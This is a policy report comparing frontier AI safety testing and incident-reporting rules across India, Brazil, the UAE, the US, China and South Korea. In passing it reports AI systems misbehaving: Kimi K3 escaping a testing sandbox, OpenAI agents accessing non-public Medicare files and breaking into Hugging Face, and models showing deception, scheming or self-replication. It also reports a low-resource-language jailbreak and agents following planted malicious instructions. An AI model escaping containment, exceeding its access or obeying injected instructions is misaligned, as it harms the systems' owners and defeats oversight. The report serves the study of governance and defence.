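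Officials have described the plan in different ways. NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law* reports that developers of the most powerful models might have to show that they have adequate safeguards before release, possibly by testing the models in a sandbox, a controlled environment cut off from real users. One option was "a vetting process before it rolls out". The law might also restrict who can use certain functions. The other NDTV report describes a much lighter approach. The government would use existing laws where it could, fill the gaps, and develop testing standards and a liability framework. The two accounts are compatible if the strict rules cover only a handful of models, but it is too early for developers to plan for a compulsory test.

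The officials also said that India needs legislation to act on such matters, unlike the United States, which can use executive power. The first advisory had this problem, since it demanded permission without a law behind it. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* forecast a 60-day consultation and possibly a bill in parliament's Budget Session, which normally opens around the end of January. If the consultation began in mid-December, it would end in mid-February, after the session had opened. The government would have little time to define a frontier model, let alone staff a body that could test one.

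### Brazil's assessments before launch

Until the bill PL 2338/2023 passes, a developer in Brazil that declines to test a model for dangerous capabilities faces no consequence under any AI law, and a developer that wants its model tested has no obvious official body to do it. The version the Senate sent to the Chamber would require some assessment but would not create an official body to do the testing.

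The process starts with a preliminary assessment of a system's risk before launch. Article 12 treats this as optional good practice for any company, but Article 29 would require it of developers of general-purpose and generative systems. They would have to compare the uses they can reasonably expect with the banned uses in Article 13 and the high-risk uses in Article 14, and decide whether the system poses systemic risk.

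Articles 25 to 28 require an algorithmic impact assessment when a system or its use is high-risk. The assessment sets out the known and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the measures to reduce them, and the system's benefits. Developers and deployers share the work according to their roles, and the conclusions are made public, except for trade secrets. A general-purpose model would not need an assessment merely because it was powerful, but an employer's use of it to screen job applicants would require one.

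Article 30 contains the duties for general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk. Before commercial release the developer would have to:

- describe the model;
- document its tests and analyses of reasonably foreseeable risks;
- document the risks that remain and that it cannot reduce;
- use only lawfully obtained data, and publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to limit its use of energy;
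- write instructions that let other companies understand and build on it.

Much of this will be familiar to a company that has prepared for the EU AI Act, which also requires technical documentation and a summary of training content. The differences between the laws matter more for frontier risk. Article 55 of the EU Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to protect them against theft. Brazil's Article 30 requires a developer to document its tests but does not prescribe any. A company could satisfy the wording by asking its model 50 easy questions about pathogens and recording the answers, though a regulator might later issue stricter rules.

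Brazil's text also has no equivalent of the EU's two-week deadline for notifying the regulator of a systemic-risk model. The developer makes the decision, and an official may learn of it only by asking. But Brazil is stricter about high-risk uses in one respect. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment falls on certain deployers, while Brazil's impact assessment also involves developers, who know more about how the system works.

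Ribeiro, the rapporteur, wants to remove risk classification from the bill. If he succeeds, Article 30 will need another way to identify the models it covers. Adding the EU's adversarial testing requirement at the same time would take one sentence and would do more to reduce frontier risks than the entire impact assessment.

### The UAE's charter and certificates

The UAE's non-binding 2024 AI charter lists 12 principles. It does not specify any tests for developers to run or any official to receive the results.

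Official certificates add little for a frontier model. The Dubai AI Seal, which the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence launched in January 2025, certifies AI companies rather than models and grades them largely by their contribution to the emirate's economy. A company needs the seal to get AI contracts from the Dubai government, but not to sell to anyone else.

The DIFC free zone has the only binding rule that resembles a test before use. Under Regulation 10, a company may use an autonomous system commercially for high-risk processing of personal data only if the system meets the certification requirements of the zone's data protection commissioner, people have defined or approved the purposes of the processing, and the company has appointed an officer to oversee the system. A bank in the zone that used a frontier model to process its customers' financial records could need certification,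 but a developer that offered the same model to the public elsewhere in Dubai would not.

### G42's own framework

The most detailed safety rules for frontier models in the UAE come from G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser. G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, were among the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments. None of the 16 was Indian or Brazilian. In February 2025 G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework, as the commitments required.

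G42's framework sets one capability threshold for models that could facilitate biological threats and another for models that could facilitate serious cyberattacks. The company considered adding thresholds for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation but left them for a later version.

G42 first compares a model's scores on relevant benchmarks with those of other companies' models. If its model scores lower than an outside model that testers have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. Otherwise it runs more thorough tests, in which evaluators use careful prompting, fine-tuning and software tools to bring out the most dangerous thing the model can do.

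A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards for deployment and security, each of which has four levels. At the second deployment level, even a determined user should not be able to get reliable help with weapons or powerful cyberattacks. At the second security level, it should be highly unlikely that criminals or a hostile state could steal the weights. If G42 cannot achieve the required level, it promises to hold the model back or restrict what it can do. Once a model reaches a threshold, G42 is to define a higher one with stricter safeguards.

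The first step saves a good deal of work. Suppose an outside model scores 70% on a biology benchmark, and its developer's extensive expert testing found that it gives novices no real help. If G42's model scores 60%, repeating the expert tests would probably find nothing. But the presumption depends on the quality of the other company's tests, and the benchmark may not measure the abilities that matter. G42's model could score lower on the benchmark and still be better at laboratory troubleshooting.

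Monitoring and filters also work only while G42 runs the model itself. G42 has helped develop Jais, a family of Arabic models with published weights. For these models, the last real control is the decision to publish the weights. No law requires G42 to follow its framework, and no Emirati regulator has a clear mandate to check that it does.

### How voluntary the American system is

Testing by the US government is also voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 for capabilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development before the models launched later that year. The companies still decided whether to release the models, and another developer could have legally refused testing.

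On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord is no substitute for CAISSI's work, because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without testing the model.

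American practice is less voluntary than these arrangements suggest. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the US government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its new Fable 5 model. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* adds that Indian access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, while the stronger Mythos 5 remained available only to the first participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme for selected organisations.

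| Country | What it asks of a developer before release | Who asks | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Voluntary codes and a report on risks in the Indian context, with no set date | MeitY, through its guidelines | No penalty; possible loss of incentives |
| Brazil | Nothing specific to AI now; preliminary assessment and documented tests if the bill passes | The Senate's text, not yet law | Nothing now; sanctions if the bill passes |
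| UAE | Adherence to principles; certification for some uses of personal data in the DIFC | Federal government; DIFC data protection commissioner | No penalty under the charter; in the DIFC, no lawful commercial use for high-risk processing |
| US, federal level | Access for testers by agreement; controls and an external auditor under the accord | CAISSI; the White House | No direct penalty, though export controls can restrict a model |

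### Whether voluntary testing suits a country that imports its models

Countries that import AI models have some good reasons not to require their own tests. Developers already test their models for the EU, for American states and for themselves, and a model's knowledge of virology is the same in every country. A small country that demanded a separate test might get the model later or not at all. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the Indian company TalentiFi-X, calls India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He wants rules for models to stay voluntary, with binding rules for those who deploy AI in areas such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He argues that a blanket law would mainly burden start-ups and the Indian offices of multinational companies.

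He would reconsider if a deployed system caused systemic harm in India or an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale. The second may happen soon. The guidelines mention that a secure government cluster for 3,000 next-generation GPUs was under construction. If each GPU performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days and reach 10^26 in just over a year. Writing a law takes longer than 39 days, so it would be better to have the rules ready before the first large training run.

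The reply to Mangalwedhe is that an importer without its own tests depends on other people's judgement and goodwill. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, an Indian company that tests AI, tells Business Standard that frontier AI needs an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay a release. He also wants tests to account for Indian languages, accents, caste, religion and economic differences. He has a commercial interest in more testing, but his point about local conditions is sound.

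Language also affects frontier risk. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Guarani. GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests when the researchers could try several of these languages, compared with about 1% in English. Newer models may do better, but testing them only in English would not show whether they do.

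The case for relying on others is weakest on access. Aryan reports that CERT-In and a few other Indian agencies had received access to Claude Mythos and then lost it when the United States restricted foreign use. CERT-In later got access for controlled tests of software in an isolated environment with limited data, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. So a foreign government decided whether India could examine a model that might be used against Indian power grids and banks. In Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos*, an unnamed Indian official also worried that other companies might release similar models without advance notice.

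A country that imports a model can rely on foreign tests of its raw capabilities, which are expensive to measure and much the same everywhere, as long as it can read the full results and not just a press release. It should test the safeguards itself, in its own languages. For India, 500 harmful requests in each of the 22 languages listed in the constitution would produce 11,000 answers. At a minute each, grading them would take about 183 hours, or a little over eight hours per language. Testers could send the requests through the public service on launch day without the developer's permission, though the terms of use might need an exception for safety research.

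A government would need bargaining power or a law to get the full results and some advance notice. India has bargaining power because of its large market. ChatGPT had about 145 million monthly users there and Gemini about 105 million, according to Outlook Business' *AI Summit 2026*, and few companies would give up that market to avoid sending a ministry a report they had already written. Brazil could add both requirements to Article 30. The UAE has a much smaller population, so it would probably have to negotiate for both as part of its investments in American AI companies and data centres.

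## Choosing which dangers to test for

A safety test can reveal only the dangers it covers. A model that refuses every request for separatist propaganda may pass an official test of political content and still write working malware. The EU and China both require tests of general-purpose AI, but they made almost opposite choices about what to test for.

### Five dangers in seven frameworks

In the table, "test" means a developer must test for the danger. "Duty" means the developer must deal with the danger but can choose how. "Guidance" means only voluntary official advice covers it. Brazil's entries describe the Senate's bill, which is not yet binding.

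| Jurisdiction | Cyberattack | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control | Harmful or politically forbidden content | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Guidance: Governance Framework 3.0, part 2 | Guidance: Governance Framework 3.0, part 2 | Duty for agents: policy of May 2026. Otherwise guidance: Framework 3.0, principle 1.5 | Test: Interim Measures, Art. 17, with GB/T 45654-2025, A.1 | Test: Art. 17, with GB/T 45654-2025, A.2 |
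| South Korea | Duty, danger not named: Art. 32 | Duty, danger not named: Art. 32 | Duty, danger not named: Art. 32 | Absent; Art. 31 covers only notice and labels | Duty for high-impact AI: Arts. 33–35 |
| India | Guidance: 2025 guidelines, risk categories | Absent | Guidance: 2025 guidelines, risk categories | Duty for platforms: IT Rules 2021, rule 3 | Guidance: 2025 guidelines, risk categories |
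| Brazil (bill) | Proposed duty, danger not named: Art. 30 | Proposed duty, danger not named: Art. 30 | Proposed duty, danger not named: Art. 30 | Proposed duty, danger not named: Art. 30 | Proposed duty for high-risk uses: Arts. 25–28 |
| UAE | Absent | Absent | Guidance: AI Charter, human oversight | Absent | Guidance: AI Charter, algorithmic bias |
| EU | Test: Art. 55(1)(a), recital 110 | Test: Art. 55(1)(a), recital 110 | Test: Art. 55(1)(a), recital 110 | Duty: Art. 55(1)(b), recital 110 | Duty: Art. 55(1)(b), recital 110 |
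| US (California) | Duty: SB 53, catastrophic risk | Duty: SB 53, catastrophic risk | Duty: SB 53, catastrophic risk | Absent | Absent |

China's "test" entries describe practice, since the national standard is formally only a recommendation that officials use in filing. The tests cover content and discrimination, while cyberattacks and weapons appear only in guidance. The EU gives more weight to cyberattacks and weapons than to discrimination. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, and the recital mentions offensive cyber capabilities, chemical and biological weapons, and models that copy themselves. The Code of Practice lists four risks that its signatories must always assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is in the recital but not among these four. A model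 framework from METR (2025), an American research group that evaluates AI systems, has the same four risks.

Developers have similar priorities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of their published safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

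California's law covers a narrower set of events than the table suggests. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds this consistent with the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters, so California and China might agree on what a catastrophe is even though they test for different things. California also counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack may fall outside the definition, even if it would have been impossible without the model.

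South Korea's Article 32 and Brazil's Article 30 name none of these dangers, so the developer decides what counts as a foreseeable risk. Such a law won't go out of date when a new danger appears. But a developer that never considers biological weapons breaks no explicit rule, and an official who objects has to argue that it should have foreseen them. In an OhmyNews commentary, 이 complains that South Korea still defines risk by where AI is used. 이 overlooks Article 32 but fairly describes the ministry's work so far, which consists of a dozen or so requests to confirm whether a system is high-impact.

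### China's clause on long-term risks

TC260's February 2024 safety requirements for chatbots in China mentioned most frontier risks. Under Chapter 4, providers were to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. They were to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the danger that someone could use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

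The clause had little force even then. Providers had to rate their compliance with chapters 5 to 8 when they filed, but the clause was in chapter 4. It also had no question bank or pass mark, so a provider could complete its safety assessment without mentioning malware.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China dropped the clause from the national standard they issued in April 2025. The closest remaining provisions are checks for backdoors, monitoring for malicious inputs, and a requirement for suitable protection when a service runs in critical infrastructure. These mostly protect the model and its host from attackers rather than protecting other people from the model.

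Officials could still reject a model that gave out a recipe for nerve gas, because the 31 listed risks include content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or breaks any other law. But a provider does not have to include questions about nerve gas in its question bank. TC260, which prepared both texts, may have omitted this requirement because it wanted the filing standard to contain only items that an assessor could check, and preferred to cover the wider dangers in a separate document.

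### TC260's governance framework

That document is the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has issued every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The first version already contained a loss-of-control scenario, in which future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more of a declaration of goals and principles.

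TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it kept the overall structure, refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them. It also went further on three frontier risks:

- **Loss of control.** AI might make a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence before seeking resources and power. A new principle called for "trusted application, preventing loss of control".
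- **Weapons.** The risk list included loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. China Daily reports the explanation that broad training datasets may contain the basics of such knowledge.
- **Open models.** Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing focus on information content.

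TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) was released on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its preface describes AI as tending to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of AI could exceed human control. A new annex on agents recommends, according to 이, giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, having a person approve high-risk actions, and cancelling the agent's credentials when it is retired. The framework also lists a much wider range of risks than Western documents do. For example, it treats export controls that cut off supplies of AI technology as a safety risk inherent in AI.

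None of this is a pass-or-fail test, so a company that ignored the advice on biological weapons could still get a filing number. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

### Red and yellow lines

China's most developed method for testing frontier risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also builds models, wrote it with Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise. The first version appeared in July 2025 and the second in July 2026. Neither organisation is a regulator or can impose requirements on other developers, although GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes them as requiring tests of extreme capabilities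 before release.

Their framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching one. If a model is below the yellow line, its developer can release it and keep monitoring it. If it is between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and control who has access. If it is beyond the red line, the developer should stop development, deployment or both. The 2026 version has specific red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

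Assessors place a model in a zone based on its test scores, where it will run and who might misuse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion text from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds society's ability to withstand the harm. It argues that developers of open-weight models should set lower warning levels because they cannot monitor users or withdraw a bad version.

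As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 people each try to misuse a model that succeeds at 20% of attack tasks. If a company hosts the model and blocks 90% of these people in time, about 20 attacks succeed. If the weights are published and nobody is blocked, about 200 succeed. The model's success rate would have to fall to 2% to bring that number back to 20, so a score that is tolerable for a hosted model could be ten times too high for an open-weight one.

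Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases this risk. Their decision is debatable, since nobody can switch off every copy of a published model. They promise to add loss of control if the evidence changes.

A fixed list of dangers can also miss one that nobody foresaw. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out criteria for grading developers' policies. Developers get credit for explaining how they chose their list and for open-ended red-teaming before release. Neither China's filing standard nor California's law requires such red-teaming.

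### What the published tests found

Shanghai AI Laboratory's first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the method to recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had reached the yellow zone.

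The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Some tests are more demanding than before, including one that examines whether agents develop harmful behaviour as they add to their own memory and tools. The update omits biological and chemical risks, the area where the first report left its most worrying question open. The laboratory may be studying these risks elsewhere, but the update cannot show whether newer models are safer in this respect. The laboratory set the risk thresholds, ran the tests and develops models of its own, so an outside check would make its results more convincing.

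Concordia AI compares many developers' models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first version, launched in November 2025, covered 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe. It combined tests of dangerous capability with tests of safeguards in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 on 19 July 2026, and in August its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That is a serious warning if the scores are comparable, but some of the rise could come from changes between versions. Because an index is not a probability, a threefold rise does not necessarily mean that an attack is three times as likely.

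The American government's tests were narrower. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Besides the jailbreak results, it found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. So the DeepSeek models were easier to misuse but less capable of doing damage in at least one area. CAISI did not measure whether the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American AI to win customers, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

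In a more recent case, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox during cybersecurity testing, according to a report by the American firm Frontier Security cited in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says the sandbox belonged to the UK AI Security Institute. One escape is too little evidence to estimate how often the model would try, but it shows that the danger is not confined to American models.

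### Which developers publish their results

No organisation appears to have published a 2026 count of the Chinese, Korean, Indian, Brazilian and Emirati developers that release frontier-risk test results. The available counts measure related things, such as how many companies have published frontier safety policies. A December 2025 list of those companies had 12 names, including South Korea's Naver and Abu Dhabi's G42, but none from China, India or Brazil. G42's framework sets thresholds for biology and cyberattacks. Naver promises to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, but that promise doesn't show that it has published any results.

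In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, signed safety commitments, including one on red-teaming, through an industry alliance. A year later the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, graded eight developers on safety. Z.AI and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus, while the best grade, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, was a C-plus. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that tests thoroughly in private would do badly. The institute graded no developer from South Korea, India, Brazil or the UAE.

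Chinese developers show some signs of progress. Z.AI helped write the open-weight framework, and in September AI Safety in China reported that the company had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. The Korea Times reports that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". But a hospital or a power company cannot learn how a particular model performed from a framework or a general warning.

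When a developer doesn't say which dangers it tested for, the omission matters more for some models than for others. A small Brazilian model well behind the frontier probably adds little to what a criminal can already download, but an open-weight Chinese model near the frontier could add a lot, and its developer may be the only organisation able to test it before it spreads.

### China's safety institute network

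China has no single equivalent of the British or Korean safety institute. Several institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and presented it around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes.

After the launch, AI Safety in China noted that CnAISDA's domestic mandate, its ties to government bodies and its ability to test models were unclear. The association does not decide whether a provider gets a filing number. Its members can test models, but developers do not have to cooperate with them, and the CAC does not have to use their results.

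China has other testers who could assess frontier risks, but they work outside the procedure that decides which models may launch. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for frontier risks built at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A major state-affiliated think tank has also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

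### Neglect, or a system that China could extend

Other evidence besides the missing clause supports the claim that China neglects frontier risks. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a list of six AI risks. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* shows that the list puts political security first and cyberattacks second, and includes neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, as AI Safety in China points out.

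Kimi K3's escape is a good reason to test Chinese models for dangers now, although some in the industry believe the danger has not yet reached China. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks".

The CAC could, however, extend its tests quickly, since officials are clearly interested in the risks from frontier models and agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. A policy that the CAC and two other agencies issued in May requires developers to improve how they detect, stop and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard also reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for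 agent safety, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, says would be the world's first.

The procedure can change quickly. TC260 released a draft of its chatbot requirements in October 2023 and the final text four months later, though another 20 months passed before the national standard took effect. The CAC can also hold products back while it writes the rules. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months until the Interim Measures were ready.

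If questions on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control were added to the current test, each of these dangers would need its own pass mark. The test has no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model could fail every new question and still pass.

They would also need a different kind of test. An assessor can judge whether an answer is discriminatory by reading it, but to find out whether a model can break into a network, testers have to give it a network to attack, software tools and time. Biological tests need specialists who can tell whether an answer would help someone in a laboratory. For cyberattacks, refusal is a poor measure of safety, because a test that rewarded refusals could deprive defenders of useful help. When Hugging Face, which hosts open models, investigated its July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it found Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 more useful than tightly restricted American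 models.

If these tests took five people three weeks per model, the 133 filings that the CAC completed in September and October would have required about 230 full-time testers. Testing only the ten most capable models each year would require three or four testers. The CAC would first have to decide which models those are, but its filing rules contain no measure of capability or training compute.

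Neglect is the more accurate description of the rules now in force. The CAC has the authority to extend its tests, but it has yet to show that it can run the kind these dangers require. The agent standard will be an early indication of whether it can. If the standard requires developers to prove that an agent stays inside its sandbox when testers try to lure it out, China will have a binding test for one form of loss of control, which neither South Korea nor California has. If it requires only activity logs and human approval, officials will be able to review an escape afterward, but developers won't have to test whether an agent can escape.

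## Reporting and handling an incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that this was one of at least four breaches of Australian government websites, and that OpenAI said the Medicare breach was unintentional and compromised no private information.

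The damage was slight, but the case exposes a gap in the rules. In October OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report a breach by their agents, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to report one (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

### Cyber rules and AI rules

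Two kinds of rule could apply to such a breach. Cyber-incident rules usually require the organisation whose network or data was harmed to report it, while AI-incident rules require the model's developer to do so. The Medicare breach fit neither kind well, because the agency that ran the portal apparently did not know about it, and OpenAI knew but had not suffered an intrusion.

China and India have binding cybersecurity rules with incident-reporting deadlines measured in hours. Deadlines are longer in the EU and California, which have binding rules written for AI. South Korea has a binding duty to monitor and respond to AI incidents, but its reporting deadlines are still in a draft notice. Brazil has only a bill, and the UAE's binding rules mainly concern personal data.

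### Detecting an incident

None of these deadlines starts until somebody notices the incident. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach sometime in August, so between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before it knew, and between 10 and 40 afterwards. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach as soon as it knew, the government would have found out more than six weeks after it happened.

Users may not see an agent's mistake. In this case the agent was researching public medical spending, and a user who received a good answer would have had little reason to ask where it came from. The developer therefore has to check what its agents do.

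Random checks would find very little. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a week, and ten of them involve unauthorised access. If staff review 1% of the tasks at random, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

Software that examined every task and recognised 80% of the intrusions would flag about eight of them. Staff would still have to deal with its false alarms, but they would probably learn of the problem within days.

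Investigators also need system logs. In April 2022, India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) issued directions that require organisations to keep them for 180 days. Logs from 18 June would be kept until 15 December, whereas a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence before August.

Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice also agree to look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. Otherwise, a developer may never see what happens inside a product that another company runs. China's incident reporting measures address a similar problem through contracts. Network operators must require their security and maintenance contractors to tell them about incidents, according to the English translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity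 Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. A contract between a developer and a deployer could include the same duty.

### Deciding whether it counts

A company that finds a problem has to compare it with the legal definition of an incident. BSA, the software industry group, sets out the EU and Californian definitions in its August comments to the South Korean ministry.

In the EU, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

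- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's term "critical safety incident" covers harm from unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

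South Korea's draft defines an AI safety incident as a case where a failure or similar problem causes a risk to materialize or seriously harms public safety. 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* describes Article 32 as a precaution against highly advanced AI going out of control. Yet if an agent exceeded its instructions, this might not count as an incident under the draft if nobody was harmed and no fundamental right was infringed.

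China's cyber measures also cover an incident only if it damages a network, an information system or its data and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* concludes that this makes the measures narrower than some of China's other recent reporting rules. Operators need to report only incidents in the top three of four severity grades. An incident reaches the lowest of these three if, for example, it affects the personal information of at least one million people or causes direct losses of at least 5 million yuan. The thresholds for the highest grade include effects on more than half a province's population and the leak of 100 million people's personal information, according to Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

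India's directions are much broader. They list 20 types of incident, including unauthorised access to systems or data, intrusions into websites, and attacks or suspicious activity affecting AI systems. An organisation does not have to show that anyone was harmed. The list predates ChatGPT, but it covers an AI agent breaking into a website better than most of the definitions written for AI. It covers other AI failures badly. For example, if a chatbot gave detailed help with a biological weapon, that might not count as a cyber incident.

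### Containing it

The developer's first job is to stop the agent, revoke any passwords or access it has, and find out whether other agents are doing the same thing. It should also save the logs and a copy of the model version involved. If engineers retrain the model and delete the old version, investigators may never establish why it misbehaved. China's measures require the incident report to cover what the operator has done to preserve the scene. China Law Library's translation renders this as "environmental protection at the incident site", apparently by mistake.

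Article 14 of China's Interim Measures sets a separate containment duty for generative AI. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as retraining, and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activities, the provider must restrict or end that person's access, keep records and report. The article suits a chatbot that produces banned content or helps a fraudster better than it suits an agent that breaks into a system, because in the agent's case the content may be legal and the user may have done nothing illegal.

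TC260, the Chinese standards committee, published an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. It covers preparation, monitoring, response and the review afterwards, and helps providers sort incidents by type and severity. The guide is voluntary and sets no binding reporting deadline of its own, but a provider whose AI service suffers a serious cyber incident in China must still meet the deadlines in the reporting measures.

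South Korea's September 2025 drafts were more detailed on containment. According to Baker Botts, they would have operators of high-impact AI monitor their systems in real time, stop or roll back problematic releases and notify users. Brazil's bill would let the authority order a company to reverse or reduce an incident's effects. None of these measures would affect copies of a model whose weights are already public.

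### Notifying the authorities

The table gives the main reporting rules. "Cyber", "data" and "AI" show what each was written for.

| Jurisdiction and rule | What starts the clock | First deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, cyber: reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025 | Awareness of an incident in the top three grades | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator | Sector regulator and police; a ministry's own cyber office; or the provincial cyberspace office | No routine publication |
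| China, AI: Interim Measures, Art. 14 | Discovery of illegal content or use | No fixed number of hours | The relevant authorities | No routine publication |
| South Korea, AI: draft notice of August 2026 | Awareness of an AI safety incident | 24 hours | Ministry of Science and ICT | No publication step in the reporting timetable |
| South Korea, cyber: Network Act | Awareness of an intrusion | 24 hours | The ministry or the Korea Internet & Security Agency | No routine publication |
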